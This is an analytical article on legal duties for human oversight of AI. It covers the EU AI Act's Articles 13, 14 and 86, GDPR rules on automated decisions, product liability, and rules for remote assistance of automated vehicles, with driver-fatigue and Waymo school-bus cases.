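Critics object that human oversight shifts responsibility to the people with the least power over the system. Corrêa and colleagues call the appointed supervisors "the last and weakest link" and argue that Article 14 focuses on technical measures while neglecting the organisation around them. They also see an underlying contradiction in organisations buying software for tasks that machines do better than people and then asking people to check the machines' work. The EDPS adds that providers may test less thoroughly if they expect a human to catch the errors.

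The reply is that Article 14 binds designers first. Its opening paragraph concerns design, the provider must identify every oversight measure, and supervision is required in addition to the other requirements for high-risk systems. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 imposes a duty on the control room operator personally. This reply is convincing on the text, but paragraph 3 of Article 14 weakens it by letting a provider rely on measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider could write "the operator shall verify every reopening" into the instructions even though the screen gives the operator no practical way to do so.

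If that happened, the provider would probably be in breach of Article 14, because the system would not enable the operator to supervise it. The motorway company could not fix the defect by giving the operator more authority. Once it had reason to believe there was a risk, it would have to report the problem and suspend use. If the screen worked well but the company assigned one operator to three times as many signs as the instructions allowed, the failure would be the company's under Article 26. Responsibility is harder to assign in cases between these two, such as when the instructions assume two operators on duty but do not say so. Liability law, rather than the AI Act, determines who compensates the victims of a crash.

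Corrêa and colleagues trace such gaps to a lack of contact between provider and deployer. The provider chooses the measures without knowing the control room, and the Act doesn't oblige the two to cooperate on them before first use. Providers can learn from deployers through monitoring after sale, but by then the signs are already directing traffic. Corrêa and colleagues argue that provider and deployer should design the measures together from the start, and that the deployer's freedom to organise its staff implies a duty to define and test the staff's tasks.

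According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the motorway company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name or trade mark on another provider's high-risk system or substantially modifies it. Article 14's design duties then apply to the company. Under the AI Omnibus, the original provider must tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. That provision gives an ordinary deployer no right to this access, so the deployer should ask for it in the contract.

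### Standards that could make the duty testable

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, addresses several of these gaps. DIN's contents list includes clauses on when providers may leave oversight measures to deployers, limits to the residual risk, overload, and testing for automation bias. It also lists separate functions to disregard, override and reverse the system's output, and to bring the system to a safe state. The headings do not show whether the draft sets numerical thresholds. DIN says the draft is not specific to any sector, so it seems unlikely to set a figure for how many motorway signs one person can watch.

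The standard is not finished. In December 2025, AESIA still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which the European committee has since divided into three. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government portal on quality and standards, lists all three parts as under development, while the standard on providers' quality management systems has already appeared. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), the standards bodies adopted a shortcut in October 2025 that lets them publish a draft without a further formal vote if the vote at the enquiry stage is positive.

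The standard will have its main legal effect only after it is published and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities will then presume that a system built to it meets the Article 14 requirements it covers. A separate international document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), was open for comment as a draft until February 2026. It gives guidance on oversight, but following it does not create that presumption. Until the European standard is ready, a provider has to justify its own choice of measures, including how much time an operator needs before a lane reopens.

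## Who is owed an explanation, and what must it contain?

An operator who watches motorway signs needs to understand an output within seconds. A lorry driver whom software has taken off the road, or a court deciding who caused a crash, has more time and needs different information. No single EU provision covers all these people. The organisation that uses a system receives instructions, the person affected can ask for reasons, and investigators and courts can obtain records. People often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, according to a business manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium).

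### The organisation that uses the system

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions for use, which contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, known circumstances that may affect them and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people
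- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training and test data
- where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, and guidance on interpreting that output
- the human oversight measures, and any changes to the system that the provider planned before the first conformity assessment
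- the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs

Almost everything on this list describes the system in general. The instructions for a cab camera that detects fatigue might state how well it works at night or with drivers who wear glasses, but they can't explain why it raised a particular alert. The provider must describe any function that explains single alerts, but the words "where applicable" suggest that the provider need not build one. The general duty to make outputs interpretable still sets a minimum, and a red light with no time, image or measurement would probably fall below it.

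General accuracy figures can also mislead an employer about how far to trust a single alert. Suppose the camera checks 10,000 one-minute periods, and drivers are drowsy in 100 of them. It detects 90 of those 100, but also raises false alerts in 198 of the other 9,900. The provider could truthfully state in the instructions that the camera is about 98% accurate, because it classified 9,792 periods correctly. But only 90 of its 288 alerts, or 31%, were correct. An employer needs to know this last percentage before it disciplines anyone. The provider can't calculate it in advance, because it depends on how often this employer's drivers are drowsy.

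### The person affected, under the AI Act

Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, to tell those people that they are subject to the system. The duty will apply from December 2027 and does not require deployers to give reasons.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that based a decision on the output of a high-risk Annex III system. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the text as it stands after the AI Omnibus.

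Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a human genuinely makes the decision. A dispatcher who considers a ranking of drivers but gives the night shift to someone other than the top-ranked driver must still explain what part the ranking played, if the decision affects a driver significantly enough.

The right doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only through Annex I, so a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi cannot use it. EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, concludes that the right matters only when the GDPR gives the person no right to an explanation. The deployer may also struggle to comply, because it has to explain a system that somebody else built, using instructions with little information about individual outputs. It should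 use the purchase contract to request the missing information.

The start date of the Article 86 right to an explanation is open to argument. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a driver could claim that the right has applied since August 2026. The employer could reply that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until the classification rules, also in Chapter III, take effect in December 2027. The employer's reading seems stronger, since Article 86 depends on that classification.

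### Why Article 86 leaves out road traffic systems

Article 86 excludes the systems in Annex III point 2, including safety components for managing road traffic. If software reopens a motorway lane too early, a driver who crashes there has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of that decision.

There are reasonable arguments for this exception. A speed limit on an overhead sign applies to everyone who passes, and the operator usually doesn't know who they are. Thousands of people could ask about a single change to the limit. Detailed answers might also help someone deceive the traffic detectors or attack the network.

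But Article 86 already filters out most trivial requests by requiring a significant effect. Security concerns would justify withholding some details or showing them only to an authority, but not refusing every explanation. The argument about anonymous crowds also fails when a system singles out one vehicle, as a detector of overweight lorries on a bridge does, or when one identifiable person has been hurt. The exception is sensible for ordinary traffic signs but broader than it needs to be.

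Article 26(11) contains no matching exception. A lorry driver turned back by the bridge detector could therefore have a right to know that a high-risk system was involved, but no right under the AI Act to learn what it measured. If the detector links the measurement to the driver, data protection law may give the driver a right to that information.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

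Companies often split such decisions. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a German credit agency calculated a score and a bank refused a loan. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, the Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The court rejected the agency's argument that only the bank had made a decision. Otherwise only the bank would owe an explanation, which it could not give because it was the agency that knew how the score worked.

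The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells risk scores for lorry drivers. If a haulier suspends whoever scores above 80, the score probably counts as the decision, even though a manager signs the letter. The seller then owes the explanation if it decides how and why to process the data, but the haulier remains responsible if the seller only follows the haulier's instructions. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", so evidence of how often managers depart from the score would matter in a dispute.

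### What "meaningful information" means

Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, Articles 13 and 14 require the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" without waiting for a request. Article 15 lets the person ask for it later. None of these articles defines the phrase.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU supplied a definition. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

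The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The company must describe them so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The company must explain the process even if it is complex. For profiling like this, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

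The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the software did. If the agency's real profile of CK differed from the one it showed her, it had to explain the difference. The explanation is meant to let her contest the decision, which she can't do if it gives her the wrong reasons.

However, a simple explanation is hard for its recipient to check. A court-appointed expert in Vienna wanted the agency to disclose the formula, CK's value for each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could test whether the agency was telling the truth. The Court of Justice did not adopt that list as a minimum. CK can still obtain her own data and check that they are correct, but checking the calculation may require an authority or a court.

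### How courts weigh trade secrets

The agency had refused to say more because it regarded its method as a trade secret. Austrian law generally excluded access where disclosure would endanger such a secret, but the Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR doesn't permit such a rule. A company that withholds information to protect a trade secret, or the privacy of other people in its data, must give that information to the competent authority or court. That body weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

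This stops companies from judging their own claims to secrecy, without forcing them to publish their software. But the process is slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law, and the ruling from Luxembourg did not come until February 2025. A driver who loses two weeks' pay is unlikely to pursue a case for that long.

### Will Article 22 change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill separate from the AI Omnibus that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 of the GDPR from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision.

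The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, the body of national privacy authorities, want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Member states have also moved away from parts of the plan. A first compromise text dropped the weakening of Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The revised text of May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its recital 38 still lets a company automate a contractual decision that a human could take.

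Loosening the necessity test would probably affect drivers more than the choice between "prohibition" and "permission", because the list of permitted cases stays much the same under either wording. Today, a haulier would find it hard to show that suspending a driver automatically was necessary when a manager could have decided the next morning. Under the looser test, the manager's availability would no longer count against automation, though the driver could still demand human review afterwards.

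The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their negotiating position. A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. The institutions can negotiate a final text only once Parliament has done so, and the current Article 22 applies until they change it.

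### What investigators and courts can obtain

An investigator needs a record of what the software received, what it showed and what the people around it did. An explanation written months later can't replace that record, especially if the provider has since updated the software. CK's case also shows that a company's account of a decision can differ from the decision itself.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, a useful log would probably include the input data, the software version, the alert threshold, the output and any human response, each with a timestamp. Providers and deployers must each keep the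 logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can demand the logs with a reasoned request.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes records more valuable to people who suffer harm. It covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they were not at fault. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside somebody else's software.

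Article 9 of the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once claimants have presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and can take steps to protect them. It can also require a party to present the evidence in an easily understandable way, so that a claimant doesn't receive only raw sensor readings. Manufacturers can seek evidence from claimants under similar conditions.

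Article 10 then eases the burden of proof. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. According to the directive's recitals, a product that lacks legally required means of logging counts as breaching those requirements. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

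A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and the court must presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but may need good logs of its own to do so.

These rules work less well when the logs have been deleted or somebody else holds them. Injured people generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the AI Act may let companies delete logs after six months. A manufacturer that no longer has the logs could argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything. The haulier may hold the only copy, and Article 9 binds only the parties to the case, which may not include the haulier. A claimant should therefore ask the haulier early to preserve its records.

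### A driver suspended after a fatigue alert

Suppose a haulier fits a camera that estimates drowsiness from a driver's eyelids and sends alerts to the office. One night it raises three alerts within 20 minutes. The next morning, the haulier suspends the driver for two weeks without pay.

The camera must be separate from the drowsiness warning that EU vehicle law requires in new lorries, because that law forbids giving the warning system's data to third parties. It isn't an emotion recognition system, because the AI Act's recitals exclude physical states such as fatigue. It is probably high-risk under Annex III point 4 if its purpose includes monitoring and evaluating drivers for the employer. If the supplier sold it only to wake drivers up and the haulier then used it to discipline them, the haulier may take on the provider's duties.

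**The driver** can demand a copy of their personal data, including any stored images, measurements and alerts. If the software imposed the suspension, or a manager merely passed it on, the GDPR also entitles the driver to an explanation, human review and a chance to contest the decision. If the manager actually made the decision, the driver would rely on Article 86 of the AI Act once it applies. A driver who worked through a digital platform would have further rights under a separate directive.

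A company could give a suspended driver a good explanation in a few sentences. It could say that the camera recorded the driver's eyes as closed for more than a third of each of three separate minutes between 02:40 and 03:00. It could add that company policy suspends drivers after three alerts in one shift but requires only a break after two, and that the manager relied on the alerts without watching the recording. The driver could then reply that an eye condition had misled the camera or that the policy was unfair. The times would also let the driver rule out some objections, such as low sun.

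The haulier normally has a month to answer a request under the GDPR and can take two more months in complex cases, so the suspension may end before the explanation arrives. Data on fatigue may count as health data, particularly if they point to a sleep disorder. If they do, Article 22 forbids a solely automated suspension unless the driver explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. Consent is a weak basis at work, because a driver who fears losing the job can't easily refuse.

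**The employer** can demand the Article 13 instructions from the provider if the camera is high-risk and its provider must meet the new duties. These should explain how the camera performs at night, whether it works less well for some groups, and how to read the logs. Article 13 gives the employer no express right to a reason for each of the three alerts, so it needs a contract for that. If only 31% of alerts are right, the employer should look at the recording before suspending anyone.

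The information **an inspector** can demand depends on which authority the inspector works for. A data protection authority can obtain all the personal data and other information it needs from the haulier and from a supplier that processes data on the haulier's behalf. Neither can refuse on grounds of secrecy, because the authority's staff are themselves bound to secrecy. A market surveillance authority can request the provider's technical documentation and logs and, under strict conditions, the source code. A road transport inspector can ask for the haulier's tachograph records of driving and rest times, which the haulier must keep for at least a year. If those records show that the haulier scheduled too little rest, the suspension may be unfair even if the alerts were correct.

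**A court** hearing the driver's challenge to the suspension could examine the alerts, the company policy and the manager's reasons, as far as national procedure allows. If the supplier claimed a trade secret, the court could inspect the material and decide how much to show the driver. The driver couldn't use the Product Liability Directive to recover lost wages alone, because it covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and certain damage to property and data.

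The directive would matter if the camera had failed to warn an exhausted driver who then hit another car. The injured people could sue the manufacturer and, once their claim was plausible, seek its test results, records of known failures and any logs it held. Because even a sound detector will miss some drowsy drivers, they would still have to show that the camera was defective, though the presumptions would help them. National law would govern a claim against the haulier for sending out an exhausted driver, and the tachograph records might be more useful for that claim than anything from the camera.

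## What do road vehicle rules require of drivers and remote staff?

The AI Act leaves the supervision of automated vehicles mainly to road vehicle law, which requires less of the person on board as software does more of the driving. Drivers using assistance systems must watch the road throughout, while those using automated lane keeping may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. A robotaxi may have no driver, and the people who help it work in a control room, perhaps on another continent. The rules specify the timing of driver warnings to the second, but most contain far less detail about the control room.

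Many of the technical rules come from a vehicle standards forum at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries apply its numbered regulations when they approve new types of vehicle. The US does not apply them and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### Driver assistance: the driver keeps watching

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that both steer and control speed but leave the driver responsible for everything the car does. The original version of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. Above 10 km/h, the car must react to a lapse within the times in this table.

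| Lapse | First request | Stronger request | Car starts to stop by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | After 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road | 10 seconds later | 10 seconds after the stronger request |
| Eyes off the road | After 5 seconds | 3 seconds later | 10 seconds after the stronger request |

If the driver is still looking away five seconds after the stronger request, the car must also order them to take back the steering. Manufacturers may warn earlier. If the car acts as late as the rules allow, a driver reading a phone at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres before the first request and 500 metres before the car has to begin stopping.

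The driver can override the system at any time by braking harder than it does or by turning the wheel. Turning the wheel must not take more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what is needed to lift five kilograms. If the car has to stop more than once in a trip because the driver is unresponsive, the system must then stay off until the car is next started.

UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring detects physical signs of inattention and cannot directly measure whether the driver is thinking about the road. It also warns that drivers supervise less as a system gets better. Later versions of the regulation nevertheless require less hands-on driving. A first set of amendments allowed cars to skip some hands-on requests and to start manoeuvres themselves. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a further set, which a UNECE working party backed in January 2026,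 permits hands-off driving on motorways. It also lets a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, on any type of road if the driver's hands are on the wheel.

ETSC, a European road safety group, objects that people are bad at watching a capable machine for long periods and then intervening in a split second. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, records that Norway thought the changes might bring assistance too close to automated driving, and that China asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added uses and did not correct safety defects, which doesn't answer China's question. The working party sent the draft to a vote in June 2026.

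### Automated lane keeping: the driver takes over on request

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, a system can drive by itself on motorway-like roads, and the driver need not watch. Whether the driver may then read or answer messages depends on national traffic law. The regulation's first version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect on 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

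The driver must stay available, so they may not sleep or move to the back seat. Within any 30 seconds, the car must detect at least two kinds of sign that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must prompt them to take over.

The system makes the same request, called a transition demand, when it approaches conditions it cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway. It must immediately switch off any film or game on the built-in screens and strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts slowing to a stop. It can do this less than ten seconds after the demand only if the car or the system has a severe failure.

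Unlike Regulation 171, which limits how long a driver may stop paying attention to the road, Regulation 157 guarantees the driver ten seconds to take over. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time, and takeover studies show that drivers need longer to understand a traffic scene than to take hold of the wheel. The rule therefore works only if the system can handle whatever happens in the meantime.

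### Regulation 185 and the safety case

UN Regulation 185 will cover automated driving more widely, including vehicles without a driver's seat. The UNECE forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. It will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object within the six months allowed by a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the US and China that do not recognise UN type approvals, and they must turn it into national rules.

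Regulations 171 and 157 set how many seconds a warning may take. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Regulation 185 relies less on fixed tests with a pass mark and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (its own argument for safety) and monitoring after sale.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a robotaxi, the manufacturer would define where and when the car may drive, list the hazards there and explain how the car deals with each. It would support the argument with simulations, track tests and road trials, and it must show that the simulations are realistic enough to count as evidence. Auditors check whether the company manages safety properly throughout the system's life, and the company must report on how the vehicles perform in traffic.

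The draft regulation described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is higher than average human driving, which includes driving while tired or drunk, but it isn't numerical. A UK proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase, and accepts more than one method. A company could model a reference driver with a set reaction time and test whether its system avoids every crash that this driver would avoid. It could also describe how a careful driver behaves, for example by slowing beside parked cars, and compare the system with that description. The two methods could give different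 results for the same car, so much will depend on the approval authority's judgement.

Some systems under the regulation need a fallback user, a person who can take over when asked. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the car must check that this person is ready before it hands over control and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. The regulation calls this safe state a "mitigated risk condition".

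The handover is still disputed. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed corrections, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. They say the text is unclear about when a handover requested by the system begins. They want the car to suspend any films and games it provides as soon as the handover begins, as Regulation 157 already requires. They would also count users as ready only if they are physically in a position to operate the controls and have responded properly to the request, which would rule out someone lying in a reclined seat with their eyes on the road.

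Vehicles must also store data for investigators. A May 2026 proposal to amend the global text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would set image recording to run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The images should show how a car behaved just before a collision, but they may miss a query the car sent to a remote assistant half a minute earlier, so investigators would also need the control room's records.

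### What the UN rules leave out

In May 2026, before the vote, a UNECE working group drew up a list of future tasks that includes remote assistance among the items the original versions of both texts do not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Draft guidance on how a vehicle should respond to police instructions does allow manufacturers to rely on remote intervention, but the group had not yet written general requirements for the people who provide it.

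In October 2026, the UK proposed sorting the many terms in use into four categories, which differ in who does the driving:

- **Remote termination** disables the automated driving until somebody lifts the ban.
- Remote fleet management means observing vehicles without driving them.
- With remote assistance, a person supplies information and the vehicle goes on driving itself.
- **Remote driving** puts a person outside the vehicle in control of it.

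The UK suggested agreeing on definitions first, without adding requirements. New requirements might later cover how a vehicle must behave when it expects remote support and doesn't get it. National and EU law already go further, but in different ways.

### The remote person in German, British and EU law

| | Germany | United Kingdom | EU type approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Technical supervisor, an individual | Licensed operator, normally a company | Remote intervention operator, one or more individuals |
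| Main tasks | Approve manoeuvres, switch off the automated driving, contact passengers after a stop | Detect and deal with problems during a journey | Confirm manoeuvres, request a stop, change the route, help passengers |
| Remote driving | Outside the role | Outside self-driving | Forbidden in this role |
| Personal qualifications | Technical training and a driving licence | Left to licensing rules | None in the definition |

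Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. If a fallen branch blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line, the vehicle stops, proposes the manoeuvre and sends the technical supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not carry it out if that would endanger people. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly, but must respond when it signals a problem and must contact the passengers without delay if it has put itself in a fallback state. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have an engineering or similar technical qualification, which is far more than most companies ask of remote staff elsewhere. Germany has had separate trial rules for remote driving since December 2025.

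The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places the main duties on organisations. A company must take responsibility for the driving system, and if no one on board is in charge, a licensed operator must deal with problems on the journey. The Act's safety standard is that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act leaves most of the operator's duties to later regulations. The government has aimed to have the whole regulatory system working in the second half of 2027.

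Under the Act, a vehicle does not count as driving autonomously while a person monitors it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A company therefore can't make up for an unreliable system by having control room staff watch every journey, ready to brake. It can still employ staff to respond to queries from the vehicle. The rule is based on what the vehicle depends on, which is a more useful test than a staff member's job title.

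The EU regulates the approval of the vehicle but little of the service around it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a remote operator may do what an operator on board could do, including confirming a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, as long as this is safe. After an emergency stop, the operator may request a move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, but the software must still do the driving. Member states decide how the vehicles may operate in traffic, so the same approved shuttle could need a qualified technical supervisor in Germany and someone with different training in a neighbouring country.

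The EU rules have also capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited production in March 2026, but only for vehicles that park themselves.

### American rules and the senator's questions

The US has many more robotaxis than Europe but no federal standard for the people who assist them, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes and can investigate defects. In July 2026 it asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on remote assistance. The comment period runs until July 2027.

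Federal regulators can still impose conditions on individual companies. Zoox needs an exemption from NHTSA because it builds robotaxis without a steering wheel. The exemption permits remote assistance, subject to training and reporting requirements.

California's motor vehicle department goes further, granting permits to test driverless cars only to companies that train their remote operators. The developer Nuro says the department reviews each of its remote assistants based in the state. Since July 2026, state law has also required a voice link that lets police and firefighters beside a driverless car speak to a remote human. An officer who sees the car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, because there is no driver to fine.

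Senator Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Their replies were published as one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries. The table combines these replies with figures the companies later gave Markey's staff. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and control room, in milliseconds (ms).

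| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay | Can staff drive remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | US | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 abroad | No |
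| Zoox | US | 333 ms at worst | No |

Tesla's staff may take direct control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and only after other measures have failed. Even this limited control would fall outside the EU definition of a remote intervention operator. Waymo has a tool that lets trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company says it has used the tool only in training.

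Markey's office treats the delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car moves about four metres in that time. The companies reply that their staff only advise and that the vehicle avoids collisions by itself. They are largely right on this point. Waymo's letter says that a request and its answer take "a matter of seconds" on average, so the person's thinking time matters far more than an extra tenth of a second on the network. A more useful figure would be how long a vehicle waits for an answer in the slowest cases.

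All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help, and their case for withholding this is weaker. May Mobility argued that firms count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead, but a common definition would solve that. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it reveals little because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's plan, and that figure would exclude requests the cars resolved themselves. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% now, which shows that the mix of causes changed but not whether the total did.

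Working conditions vary just as much. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and must have a Philippine driving licence but don't need an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local US road rules and leaves collisions and other complex events to a team in the US. It also had an outside auditor check its programme against an industry code in 2025.

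In a letter of 31 March, Senator Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. He accepted that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard. All seven companies had assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

### The school bus in Austin

A case from Austin, Texas, casts doubt on that assurance. The account below is from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), preliminary findings by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency.

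At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. It was light and the road was dry. The bus flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms, the hinged signs that tell other drivers to stop. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law required oncoming traffic to stop too.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. There was no crash.

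The software was right to stop, but the agent's answer led it to make a mistake. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to explain the error, because the agent was at one of Waymo's American sites, where the typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved. The agent may have misread the scene or had a poor view of the signals. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

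It is also unclear why the car accepted the answer. The companies' examples of advice that a vehicle would reject involve physical hazards, such as a cyclist about to enter the suggested path. Passing a school bus is illegal even if the lane is empty, because a child may run out from behind it, and a check for obstacles would not necessarily detect that risk. The car's query also concerned the very fact its software was uncertain about, so the car may have had little basis for overruling the reply. The German rule that a vehicle must refuse dangerous manoeuvres would have the same problem if the software detected no one in danger.

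The problem with school buses was already known. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October 2025, and in December Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Two days after this incident, Austin's school district reported another, involving a bus on a route for pupils with special needs. Better software may reduce how often a car requests help from remote staff, but a wrong answer from them can still lead the car to make a mistake. One remedy would be to require a second opinion before a car passes anything its software identifies as a possible school bus. This would add a few seconds of waiting at a place where drivers already have to wait.

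### When every car asks at once

Three weeks before a car in Austin received a wrong answer from remote staff, cars in San Francisco were left waiting for answers. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo later said in a blog post that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

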